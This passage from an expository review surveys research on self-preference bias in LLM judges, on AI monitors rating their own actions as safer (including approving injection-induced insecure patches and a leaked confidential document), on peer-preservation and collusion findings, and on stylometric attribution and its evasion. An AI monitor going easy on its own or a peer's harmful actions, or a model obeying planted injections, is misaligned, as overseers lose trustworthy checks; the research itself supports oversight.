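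Some of that difference arises because GPT-5, a strong programmer, fails mainly on subtle points that any judge may overlook. Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with three capable models, one at a time, using only tests that both models had failed. The ratios fell to between 5.5 and 12.3, still well above 1 but based on fewer than 250 tests each. GPT-oss-120B, an open model also from OpenAI, was more lenient with GPT-5's failures (a ratio of 8.95) than with its own (5.97). Correct self-recognition cannot explain that result, although the model may have mistaken GPT-5's code for its own.

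The bias was much smaller elsewhere. On IFEval, a benchmark of simple instructions, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two clearly. On HealthBench, which covers medical conversations, the researchers had to use the majority vote of five judges as the correct verdict. By that standard, GPT-5 gave its own answers about 4.6 points out of 100 more than its usual leniency would predict. Llama 4 Maverick scored its own answers more harshly than those of other models, with a ratio of 0.71.

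### Predictable text and recognized text

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka and Takahashi (2024) proposed that judges favor text they find easy to predict. They found that models rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did, whether or not the judge had written it. This would explain self-preference without requiring judges to recognize their own answers.

Later measurements suggest that predictability is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined judges choosing between answers in different languages and found correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between relative perplexity and preference. Squaring these correlations shows that perplexity accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. The judge also favored English answers over Chinese ones when the difference in perplexity was the same. However, the experiment tested the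 effect of language, and the results could differ for authorship.

Pombal and colleagues tested the idea directly on self-preference, using nine open models. For each judge, they sorted the outputs by perplexity and recalculated the ratio within the lowest quarter, where all the outputs were easy for the judge to predict. The ratio was 1.48 on code, 1.03 on the medical conversations and 0.94 on simple instructions, where the result was compatible with no bias. So predictability does not seem to explain the bias on code, although a judge's own outputs may still have been somewhat more predictable than the others within that quarter.

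The same researchers asked each judge whether it had written each output. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for programs the judge had written and claimed, and 0.72 for those it had written but did not claim. The figures were 1.01 and 0.78 on the medical conversations, and 1.16 and 1.09 on simple instructions. Recognition would produce this pattern, at least on code. The same pattern would also appear if judges claimed programs because they had already decided the programs were correct.

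### Telling a judge that an answer is its own

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style from the experiment. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, a fixed list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as events and characters. Each model chose the 20 most useful for a story, and did so 30 times. All ten then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities like originality and coherence. Every model chose from the same sentences, so only its choices could identify it. A simple classifier still identified the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

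With the sources hidden, seven of the ten judges gave higher average scores to their own selections than to those of other models. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The average self-preference fell to 0.003 points after the researchers excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores and adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. Results for individual judges still varied considerably, so some may favor their own selections while others mark theirs down.

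This result counts somewhat against shared opinion as a general explanation, since each model had consistent tastes and one might have expected it to reward them. However, choosing useful ingredients and scoring originality require different standards. The result is weaker evidence about familiar wording, because the judges weren't shown anyone's wording.

In the second part, Chae and colleagues told the judge that a selection was "your own selection" or that it came from "another language model". Neither label names a model, which avoids the problem of reputation in the 2024 label experiment. They used pairs of selections that the judge had scored almost equally without labels, and tried both labels on each selection. Scores were an average of 0.43 points higher with the "own" label than with the "other" label. All ten judges scored selections higher under the "own" label, and six of them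 both raised scores for that label and lowered them for the other. True authorship made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because the researchers had matched the pairs on the judge's earlier scores.

They repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals, which a separate model had rewritten into a common style. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. Khullar and colleagues' self-attribution bias is a related effect, in which a message's position in the conversation, rather than a label, marks it as the judge's own.

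### Medical answers and revealed names

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in the course of their work. Every model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it.

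A positive value means that the model that wrote the answer ranked it closer to first than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, 2.94 places. The published averages imply that Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Across all judges the bias was 1.22 places, and it was positive for each one.

Claude Opus 5's moderate bias score of 0.97 is close to the highest it could have received. The other judges ranked its answers at about 2.0 on average, and Opus ranked them at about 1.04, where 1 is the best possible rank. The measure therefore understates the bias of models whose answers the other judges also rank highly.

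For 200 of the questions, the researchers repeated the ranking with the author's name on every answer. The average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Ansari and colleagues conclude that judges respond mostly to features such as style, formatting or ways of reasoning, and that hiding names gives little protection. The small change does show that names add nothing to the bias, but recognition could still matter, because the names would have given no new information to judges that had already recognized their answers. A judge may also fail to connect a name with itself, as GPT-5 did when it dismissed "gpt-5" as fake in Bai and colleagues' experiment. The label "your own selection" is unambiguous, which may be why it had a clear effect.

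Comparing the ranks that different judges give the same answer controls for the answer's quality, but not for differences in the judges' standards. A model whose standard for a good medical answer is that it lists every option will write such answers and rank them higher. Doctors have not finished their own blind review of the answers, so it is not yet known whether Sol or the other judges came closer to a doctor's view.

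### Judges from the same family

Ansari and colleagues reported that judges ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than outside judges did. That average includes each judge's own answers, so it can't be used to tell whether a judge favors other models in its family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by never letting a judge score its own output. Judges from four open families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

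The researchers measured family bias by comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, a gap of 7.6 points. The gap was the same for Yi's answers, which received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. The average gap over the four families was 6.7 points, and adding people's verdicts on 248 of the comparisons to the analysis did not reduce the effect. Comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers gave Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi none, but this mostly reflected quality, because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest.

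Predictability mattered more here than in the rubric experiments. Answers had an average perplexity of about 2 for judges from the same family and about 4 for other judges. When the researchers added this difference to their statistical model, the estimated effect of sharing a family fell by 61%. They caution against reading this as the share caused by familiarity, since a judge may find certain answers both more predictable and better for the same underlying reason. The task may explain the contrast with Pombal and colleagues, because familiar phrasing has more room to influence a general preference between two answers than a verdict on whether a program passes a test.

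### Mixed panels of judges

If each judge favors its own family, a panel of judges from several families should cancel some of the bias. Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of five judges, one each from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, GPT and Claude families. On code, the ratio fell from 20.15 to 4.18 for GPT-5's outputs and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet's. On simple instructions, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

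The panel needed at least three votes to pass a test that GPT-5 had failed, so at least two judges from other families must have made the same error. The remaining 4.18 of the apparent bias, originally 20.15, therefore probably reflects errors that are hard to spot. The five judges also agreed more than chance would predict on tests that every model had failed. The only correct verdict on those tests was "failed", so the judges were making some of the same mistakes, and a majority vote does not remove a mistake that most judges make.

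The choice of judges also affects a panel's results. Awuni and colleagues found that when one judge came from the same model family as one of the two candidates, the panel reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Some judges add little but noise. The Gemma judge, for example, picked a different winner in 78.8% of pairs when the two answers swapped places.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests using one family of models only for judging, not in the systems under test, but warns that shared training data may preserve the bias. Longer reasoning is a less certain remedy. Chen and colleagues found that it made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers, but Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence of a benefit after their correction, and more reasoning effort did not reduce GPT-5's bias on simple instructions.

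### How much of the preference comes from recognition

No experiment has changed recognition in ordinary text while leaving everything else the same, so its contribution to self-preference can only be estimated. The best starting point is Roytburg and colleagues' finding that, on average, about a tenth of judges' preference for wrong answers was specific to their own answers. Part of that probably came from familiar wording or repeated mistakes. For Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma 2 9B on open-ended requests, the specific part was about half, so recognition could account for more of the preference.

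The label experiment shows that a judge can change its score when it believes an answer is its own. Without labels, a judge is rarely so sure. Suppose, hypothetically, that a judge identifies 20% of its own answers and 5% of other models' answers as its own, and reacts to that belief as strongly as to a label. The average advantage for its own answers would be 0.43 × (0.20 − 0.05), or about 0.06 points on a 7-point scale. The effect stays small unless recognition is much better than most direct tests have found.

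Recognition therefore looks like a minor cause in most of these experiments. On math and code, a judge can repeat its own mistake without knowing who wrote the answer. On open-ended questions, a preference of 6.7 points for a sibling model's answers shows that something shared across a model family is enough to cause bias, and predictable wording is the best candidate so far. The OpenAI judges' biases are the hardest to explain without recognition. They were the largest in both the code tests and the medical rankings, and nobody has yet separated recognition from shared opinion in a gap as wide as Sol's three places.

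## Experiments on monitors that check their own actions

Researchers experimenting on judges struggled to change whether a judge recognized an answer without also changing the answer. Khullar and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the text the same and changing where it appeared. They showed a monitor an action either in a new conversation, as if a user had pasted it in, or in an ongoing conversation, as if the monitor had produced it earlier. Monitors were often more lenient in the ongoing conversation, especially if they really had produced the action.

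### One action in three places

The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. They used three prompt formats.

| Format | Where the action appears | When the model rates it |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | In the user's message, in a new conversation | In its first reply |
| Previous turn | In an earlier assistant message | In its next reply |
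| Same turn | In the reply the model is writing | At the end of that reply |

The previous-turn format is practical for developers because they can easily add a follow-up question to the agent that did the work. Answering it takes little extra compute, since the model can reuse its earlier computation on the conversation.

In the first coding task, models wrote patches (sets of changes to a program) for bug reports from the SWE-bench benchmark and rated each patch's correctness from 0 to 10. To get enough wrong patches, the researchers chose bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix. They ran each project's tests to find out which patches worked. The second coding task used the planted comments that led models to write insecure code. These comments are prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads while working. The researchers kept only the patches that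 had followed the injection, so the monitor should have objected to all of them.

Two other tasks involved using a computer. One had 200 prepared scenarios, half of them phishing or scam emails. In the other, an assistant threatened with replacement handled a company's email and could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

### Worse ratings for the monitor, better ratings for the patch

In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve a patch that implemented a prompt injection's instructions when the patch was presented as the monitor's own work. The ratio doesn't show what share of these patches the monitor approved, since a rise from 2% to 10% and a rise from 15% to 75% are both fivefold.

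The AUROC scores for code correctness are easier to interpret.

| Author of the patches | Fresh context | Previous turn | Same turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor itself | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Another model | Not given | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The monitor rated a failing patch above a working one in about 1 in 100 pairs in a fresh context and about 11 in 100 in the same turn. Ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, since an equal rise would have left the order unchanged.

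On the computer tasks, Claude Opus sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals like this were uncommon, but reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. An earlier version of the work, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), reports that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after the researchers forced them to click it.

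Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason at greater length did not consistently reduce the bias. Every model showed the bias on at least one task, but not on all of them. The evidence is weakest for a set of ethical essays that the monitors had not written. According to the paper's text, favorable shifts were more common on these essays, but its ranking of the ten models lists three that became more lenient and seven that became harsher.

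### What a fixed text rules out

A judge that rates a patch highly because it prefers its own phrasing, shares the author's opinions, or correctly sees that the work is good should rate it equally highly in either place. None of these reasons can explain by itself why an identical patch gets a better rating after it is moved. This separates self-attribution bias from most of the self-preference found in scoring experiments. It also limits what stylometry can contribute, because a disguise changes only the text, and the researchers produced the bias, and could remove it, with the text unchanged.

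Telling the monitor who wrote the patch did not cause the bias either. Khullar and colleagues presented the same insecure patches in a fresh context and attributed them to the monitor itself, to another model, or to no one. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the 10-point scale across these conditions.

This seems to conflict with the label experiment by Chae and colleagues, but part of the conflict disappears when the effects are compared as percentages of each scale's range. Their "own" label added 0.43 points to story selections, about 7% of the range from 1 to 7, and 0.20 points to research proposals, about 2% of the range from 1 to 10. Half a point on Khullar and colleagues' scale is 5%, so an effect as small as the one for proposals could fit within what they treat as a small difference. The tasks also differ, since an insecure patch has a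 definite fault while the originality of a story is a matter of taste.

Authorship labels can matter a great deal when a question has no agreed answer. In the moral dilemmas of *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-4o committed to a position 91% of the time when the prompt presented it as the model's own, and 17% when the prompt attributed it to another AI. The gap was only 5 to 27 percentage points in five newer models. Anthropic's tests also found a smaller effect in newer models. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the company's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, telling that model or Claude Opus 4.6 that Claude had written a transcript changed its rating by less than 0.2 points out of 10, while the older Haiku 4.5 showed clear favoritism.

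### Why the monitor's own actions gained most

Position alone does not explain the bias either. When Khullar and colleagues put another model's patch in the monitor's earlier turn, the shift was usually much smaller and often disappeared. This also suggests that the follow-up question was not simply a milder prompt, which should have helped every patch about equally.

One might then expect monitors to favor their own patches in a fresh context too. A reader raised this question under the researchers' online summary, *Self Attribution Bias: When AI Monitors Go Easy on Themselves*, and proposed a control for the fact that some models write worse code and some monitors are stricter. With S(A, B) for the average suspicion that monitor A assigns to actions by model B,

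leniency = [S(A, B) + S(B, A)] / 2 − [S(A, A) + S(B, B)] / 2.

Each model appears once as monitor and once as author in both halves, so differences in strictness and code quality cancel out. Khullar replied with a grid of ratings for every pairing of monitor and author. The grid showed that monitors were barely more lenient toward their own code in a fresh context.

The effect on code therefore seems to need two ingredients:

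| | Fresh context | Monitor's earlier turn |
|---|---|---|
| Another model's patch | Starting point | Little or no shift for most pairs |
| The monitor's own patch | Minimal extra leniency | Large shift |

Khullar and colleagues infer that the monitor somehow recognizes its own answer. That is plausible, but it could do so without relying on style. At least three mechanisms would produce this pattern.

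A monitor might notice that an inserted patch is not in its own style, and so not accept the patch as its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They chose questions of taste that a model always answered the same way, such as whether it preferred independent or blockbuster games, and inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's side of the conversation. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned text it had written. Anthropic's models were much more likely to identify inserted reasoning when a different model had reworded it. Inserted text that imitated the model's own answers was harder to detect.

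The same study also shows that models can easily appear to recognize their own style when they are responding to other cues. On coding transcripts, some models were more likely to claim the work if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally added to GPT-5.2's messages, and removing the tags changed how often models claimed the transcripts. In more tightly controlled conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 distinguished original from replaced turns with an AUROC of 0.80. But models almost never objected to a replaced turn when the researchers only asked them to continue.

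A monitor could respond to a patch's content instead of its style. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that a model can compare its reply with a plan it formed while reading the request. Such a plan would match the monitor's own patch but often not another model's. If the monitor is responding to this match, rewording the patch would have little effect on its response.

The third possibility is that a model's confidence in predicting its own text carries over into its verdict. The same researchers found that a model's uncertainty is lowest on its own text in the assistant's turn, but nobody has shown that this affects the verdict.

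Training habits alone explain the results less well. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models missed errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from outside, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. It links the problem to training text that seldom shows a model correcting itself, and found that inserting a word such as "But" or "However" restored some corrections. This could explain why the assistant's turn makes a model less critical, but not why the shift in Khullar and colleagues' tests was so much smaller when the patch in that turn came from another model.

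To distinguish the effects of style and content, a researcher could take a monitor's own bad patch, rename its variables and rewrite its comments without changing what the program does, then put the patch back in the monitor's earlier turn. A smaller bias would suggest that style matters. Khullar and colleagues did not vary the text this way, so their results support some role for recognition but do not show that the monitor recognizes its own style.

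### Why tests on fixed examples overrate monitors

A developer who tested the same-turn monitor on a fixed set of another model's patches would have measured an AUROC of 0.99, but the monitor's AUROC on its own patches was 0.89.

The error would also make a threshold based on other models' patches too low for the monitor's own. Suppose failing patches from other models nearly always score below 6, so a developer approves anything rated 6 or higher. If the monitor adds two points to its own failing patches, those it would otherwise have rated 4 or 5 will pass. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the error follows from the experiment, because the inflation was greatest for bad patches.

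The gap between 0.99 and 0.89 is less certain than it looks, because the paper is inconsistent about which model was the monitor. According to the text, it was Claude Sonnet 4. According to a chart caption, GPT-5 rated its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code in the comparison. If the caption is right, some of the gap could reflect a difference between the two monitors. This doubt doesn't apply to the drop from 0.99 in a fresh context to 0.89 in the same turn, because the monitor rated its own patches in both cases.

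Tests on a monitor's own actions also have a weakness, because they need bad actions from that monitor and a well-behaved model rarely produces them. Khullar and colleagues had to use injections to provoke insecure patches. Some monitors still showed a bias in the prepared computer scenarios, even though those scenarios did not come from the monitors, so a fixed test set may reveal part of the problem on some tasks.

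### How recognition would affect missed actions

A simple calculation shows what recognition could cost when a monitor reviews a copy of itself. Let r be the share of the copy's bad actions that the monitor recognizes as its own. If it treats the rest as it would treat a stranger's, then

share missed = r × (share missed when recognized) + (1 − r) × (share missed for strangers).

Suppose the monitor misses 40% of the bad actions it recognizes as its own and 10% of the rest. If it recognizes 70% of the copy's bad actions, it misses 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% = 31% of them. If it recognizes 20%, it misses 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%. A disguise that lowered recognition from 70% to 20% would almost halve the misses, but even with a perfect disguise, the monitor would still miss 10% of the bad actions.

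The values for all three inputs are illustrative, and researchers know much more about some of the inputs than others:

| Input | Value used | What experiments have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Misses for strangers' actions | 10% | Measurable with an ordinary test set, though the result depends on the monitor and the task |
| Recognition of its own actions | 70% or 20% | Measured for texts when a researcher asks who wrote them, but not for actions during monitoring |
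| Misses for recognized actions | 40% | Not measured in monitors |

The fivefold rise in approvals can't supply the missing figure, because it came from a format in which the conversation presents the patch as the monitor's own work, and because it averages over all patches, whether or not the monitor recognized them. The closest evidence is from Pombal and colleagues, whose judges were more lenient toward failing programs when they claimed to have written them, but that leniency may not come from recognition either.

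The recognition values may be too high for a monitor that reads one action at a time. St. Amand and colleagues found an average accuracy of 54% on single texts, which means that models claimed their own texts only 8 percentage points more often than other models' texts. If a monitor recognized actions no better than that, and was just as lenient toward other models' actions when it mistook them for its own, its miss rate would be only 0.08 × 30 = 2.4 percentage points higher for its own bad actions than for other models'. Such a small difference would resemble the minimal leniency in the fresh-context grid. But the grid would look the same if monitors easily recognized their own patches and treated them no differently, so it cannot show whether recognition or the leniency that follows from it is small.

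### Review in a fresh context

Khullar and colleagues propose copying the action and the relevant transcript into a new conversation before asking for a verdict. Based on their evidence, this removes most of the bias, though the model has to read the material again. It is also easier than disguising style and doesn't risk damaging the evidence the monitor needs.

Reviewing in a fresh session may not help much with ordinary proofreading. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 planted errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts. The F1 score was 28.6% in a fresh session, 27.1% in the session that had produced the piece, and 21.7% for a second review in that same session. The fresh session's advantage was statistically reliable only over the second review. Song had first reported a clear advantage over a single review too, but withdrew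 that conclusion after excluding a run with unverifiable records. The fresh reviews were also in English and the others in Korean, which could have affected the scores.

The small difference does not necessarily contradict Khullar and colleagues. Song planted the errors instead of using mistakes the model had made while working, and self-attribution bias is weakest for material the model did not produce. Searching for errors also involves a less direct judgment of approval than rating risk does.

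Some studies found little or no leniency to remove. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title after testing four models on work they had actually written. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own answers was, if anything, too severe. It caught more errors than any other reviewer but also rejected 35% of correct answers, and final accuracy did not clearly improve. A reviewer from another model family caught fewer errors but improved accuracy, because 43% of its rejections led to a repair, compared with 15% for self-review.

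A fresh context cannot correct a misunderstanding that the monitor shares with the agent, but a different model might if it is good enough. In 900 review sessions for *When Does a Second Model Help* (2026), Song found that a single review by a strong model from another developer scored highest, though not significantly above a fresh review by the agent's own model. Smaller models from other developers offered no advantage. For important actions, the sensible default is therefore a strong monitor with a fresh context, plus a second strong model if the budget allows.

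### Leniency and deliberate collusion

The result for stated authorship supports Khullar and colleagues' view that their monitors were lenient without scheming. A monitor that wanted to protect its copies would have reason to rate a patch more leniently when told that the same model wrote it, but telling monitors this barely changed their ratings. The bias appeared when the monitor's own work came earlier in the conversation, which looks more like a person's reluctance to reverse a decision than loyalty to another instance.

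This is not proof, since a scheming monitor might distrust the label or suspect a test. We also can't tell from the ratings whether a monitor that gave a leak 0 out of 10 had privately recognized it as dangerous.

Evidence on deliberate cooperation comes from other kinds of experiment. Mahbub and Feng mention in their informal account that training for self-recognition roughly tripled the rate of collusive verdicts, but their definition of collusion includes unintended favoritism. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports that all eight models tested acted to protect another model in some situations without being told to. The researchers had described the other model to them, so the study provides no evidence that a monitor would identify a copy by its writing and then cover for it.

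## Forensic tests of authorship attribution on plain and disguised human writing

Researchers have tried to hide human authors from stylometry since about 2006. Their experiments are the longest record of how much disguising a text lowers attribution accuracy and how easily an analyst can undo the disguise. However, part of the drop in accuracy credited to disguise in the best-known experiment came from a change of topic.

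### Accuracy without disguise

Attribution works well with enough text. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (Wang, 2023) cites one classifier that picked the right author from 50 candidates more than 90% of the time, and another that picked the right blogger from 100,000 more than 20% of the time. Classifiers can also tell people apart when an experimenter sets the topics. In a Dutch study that Wang describes, eight students with similar educations each wrote nine such pieces, and a classifier told pairs of students apart with over 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

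Accuracy falls as the list of candidates grows, though the advantage over guessing can increase. For *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2026), Wang, Juola and Riddell collected about 7,000 words of earlier formal writing from each of 21 people, who then wrote about 500 words describing their neighborhood. The main classifier was a support vector machine, which separates authors with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. It identified the right writer 49% of the time from five candidates, 37% from ten and 30% from 20. Its accuracy was 2.4 times chance with five candidates and six times chance with 20.

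These scores are lower than the 82% that the same kind of classifier reached with 40 candidates on essays collected for *Adversarial Stylometry* (Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, 2012), but that test was easier. The classifier was trained on nine tenths of the essays and tested on the rest, so someone who had submitted several papers on one subject was easy to identify by the subject. The neighborhood descriptions all shared a topic that had little to do with anyone's earlier writing. They also differed from the earlier writing in genre and occasion, and the two experiments had different participants, so topic may not explain the whole gap.

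Attribution also depends on the amount of text. According to Wang's survey, it usually requires several hundred words of disputed text and several thousand from each candidate. In an early study of 68 internet users who had each posted at least 5,000 words, researchers split each user's posts in half. For 40 of the users, the two halves were closer to each other than to any other half. A short threatening note contains much less text than these samples.

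In most of these tests, the true author is also always on the list of candidates. Brennan and colleagues imagine a company with about 100 employees that traces an anonymous letter to one of them with over 90% probability. That figure assumes an employee wrote the letter. If there were a 40% chance that someone else did, such as a former employee, the classifier's choice would be correct only 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the time. An analyst can add a "none of these" option to the classifier or use verification, which tests each candidate separately. According to Wang, one verification system reached an F1 of about 0.79 on reviews by 64,248 Amazon users, even with the content words hidden.

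### From laboratory accuracy to evidence in court

In 2013, analysts used stylometry to compare common words and four-character sequences in *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel by "Robert Galbraith", with those in J. K. Rowling's books. They concluded that Rowling had written it, and she confirmed this. But a novel provides far more text than most court cases do. Stylometry has also had failures. Brennan and colleagues recount that English courts in the 1990s heard evidence from "cusum", which measures how consistent one feature of a person's writing is across documents. Critics later attacked its accuracy.

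Federal judges in the United States consider a method's known or potential error rate when they decide whether to admit expert evidence. The Supreme Court introduced this criterion in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) but set no maximum rate. Many forensic scientists, especially in Europe, also want experts to report the strength of the evidence as a likelihood ratio (LR), here the probability of the evidence if the suspect wrote the text divided by its probability if someone else did. The court then combines this ratio with the other evidence, such as who had access to the computer. Courts do not generally require a likelihood ratio, but it shows how weak the evidence for a correct attribution can be.

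Machine Zone, a mobile game company, sued the anonymous author of a critical review on Glassdoor, a site where employees rate their employers. An appeals court let Glassdoor keep the author's identity secret, and the company never tried stylometry. Wang's survey includes a simulation of such an attempt, with 17 writers and a text by one of them standing in for the review. A classifier based on function words ranked that text's author first, with a probability of 0.18.

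An accuracy score counts that as a complete success. As evidence, it is weak. With 17 equally likely candidates, the odds against any one of them start at 16 to 1. If the classifier's probabilities are reliable, the likelihood ratio is

(0.18 / 0.82) / (1 / 16) = 3.5.

A likelihood ratio of 3.5 would raise an even chance that the suspect wrote the review to 78%. If the case started with 17 equally likely suspects, the same ratio would leave an 82% chance that the top-ranked suspect did not write it.

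Forensic researchers can test likelihood ratios on pairs of texts whose authors they know. A common measure, the log-likelihood-ratio cost, is

Cllr = ½ [mean of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-author pairs + mean of log₂(1 + LR) over different-author pairs].

Lower scores are better, and an expert who always reported a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way, would score 1. Before averaging, a ratio of 20 adds 0.07 if the two texts have the same author and 4.4 if they don't. This measure penalizes a confident mistake much more than a hesitant one, whereas plain accuracy counts them equally.

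No single error rate applies to stylometry as a whole. The support vector machine was wrong 18% of the time on familiar kinds of essays with 40 candidates, and 51% of the time on neighborhood descriptions with only five. A laboratory error rate is relevant to a case only if the test resembled the case in topic, genre, length and the range of possible authors. *A Call for Clarity in Contemporary Authorship Attribution Evaluation* (Riddell, Wang and Juola, 2021) also notes that results in frequently cited attribution papers have proved difficult to reproduce. An error rate measured on undisguised writing may be of little use if the author was trying to disguise their style.

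### Fourteen changes per thousand words

The Federalist Papers are 85 essays published anonymously in the late 18th century to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the American Constitution. Scholars disputed the authorship of 12 of them, and most stylometric studies favor James Madison over Alexander Hamilton. In *Obfuscating Document Stylometry to Preserve Author Anonymity* (2006), Kacmarcik and Gamon found that about 14 changes per thousand words were enough to move the attribution from Madison to Hamilton.

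As Brennan and colleagues point out, however, Kacmarcik and Gamon changed the word counts that a program had extracted from the essays, not the essays themselves. Lowering the count of a common word in a table is easy, but removing the word from real sentences usually means adding or changing others, which alters more counts. The 14 changes therefore better indicate how few features the classifier depended on than how much work a writer would have to do.

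*A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* (2022) reports that unmasking detected the disguise. Unmasking trains a classifier to tell two texts apart, deletes the features it relied on most, and repeats. Two authors usually differ in many small ways, so accuracy falls slowly. If one person wrote both texts, a few features may account for most of the difference, and accuracy drops sharply once they are deleted. Unmasking can therefore detect a disguise that changes only the most revealing words, because the rest of the writing stays the same.

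### People hiding their own style

To test disguise on actual writing, Brennan and colleagues recruited 45 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and collected at least 6,500 words of earlier formal writing from each. The participants then wrote two new passages of about 500 words each. In the first, they described their neighborhood while trying to hide their identity, with no advice on how to do it. In the second, they narrated their day in the third person while imitating the novelist Cormac McCarthy, after reading a 2,500-word sample from *The Road*. The task took about an hour.

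Three classifiers attributed each text to one of 5 to 40 candidate authors. One was a neural network that used a few simple measures, such as sentence length and readability. Another used the words an author chose when many synonyms were available. The third and most accurate was a support vector machine with 557 features, 403 of them function words.

Brennan and colleagues conclude that obfuscation made all three classifiers no better than guessing, but in their detailed results the support vector machine stayed above chance. Imitation also reduced accuracy to around chance or below. When the researchers added McCarthy as a candidate, the classifiers attributed up to 67% of the imitations to him, though the support vector machine did so about half as often as the others.

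Most participants seem to have used the same simple tactic. Many said they had "dumbed down" their writing, and the disguised passages did have shorter words and sentences. Sharing a tactic may make people harder to tell apart, but it also makes their passages easier to recognize as disguised.

Brennan and colleagues tested machine translation separately, on existing passages from a smaller group of 12 authors. Software translated each passage into German, Japanese or both in turn, and then back into English. With Google Translate, the synonym method's accuracy changed little, from 84.5% before translation to 84.8% through Japanese and 80.5% through German. The accuracy of a support vector machine using the simpler set of measures fell more, from 65.1% to 46% through Japanese and 50.1% through German. The researchers judged translation ineffective, and it often damaged the meaning.

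### Which results held up

Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on the original passages, and both manual disguises again lowered accuracy sharply. But according to Wang's survey, which describes an earlier report of this work, the support vector machine with properly scaled features still identified about 35% of the obfuscated passages among five candidates (chance is 20%) and 15% among 40 (chance is 2.5%). The strongest classifier's results therefore contradict the claim that obfuscation reduces every method to chance.

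Wang and colleagues then ran the experiment again with new participants. The original had no control group, and each disguise came with its own writing task, so nobody could tell whether the disguise or the task had caused the fall in accuracy. This time everyone described their neighborhood, and Wang and colleagues randomly assigned them to write normally (21 usable participants), hide their style (27) or imitate McCarthy (17). They also translated the 21 normal essays out of English and back.

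| Candidates | No disguise | Obfuscation | Imitation | Through Japanese | Through German | German, then Japanese | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.9% | 29.4% | 34.5% | 34.8% | 38.9% | 39.7% | 20% |
| 10 | 36.6% | 14.0% | 21.5% | 23.6% | 26.5% | 28.9% | 10% |
| 15 | 32.3% | 7.4% | 19.4% | 20.8% | 23.6% | 25.1% | 6.7% |
| 20 | 30.2% | 4.3% | Too few writers | 19.6% | 22.6% | 23.6% | 5% |

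Both manual methods worked again, but this time obfuscation was clearly better than imitation, the reverse of the original study's result. Wang and colleagues suggest that McCarthy's style may be easier to adopt when narrating a day than when describing a neighborhood, or that their participants varied in skill.

The correction mainly concerns the size of the effect. With ten candidates, people who made no attempt to hide were identified only 37% of the time, and obfuscation lowered that rate by 23 percentage points. This is a large drop, but much smaller than a comparison with the original study's baseline would suggest.

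The same problem had made translation look less effective than it was. In 2012, the manually disguised passages were harder to attribute partly because they were on a new topic, while the software translated old passages. Once all the methods were measured from the same baseline, translation through Japanese did about as well as imitation. Better software may also have contributed, since Google replaced its statistical system with a neural one in 2016. Translating through both languages was less effective than using Japanese alone, so extra processing does not always improve the disguise.

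Translation still left obvious clues. One writer's misspelling "optomistic" was unchanged after translation through German, and such an error could identify someone who makes it regularly. Sentences rarely lost their meaning, and those that did were mostly ungrammatical or unusual in the original.

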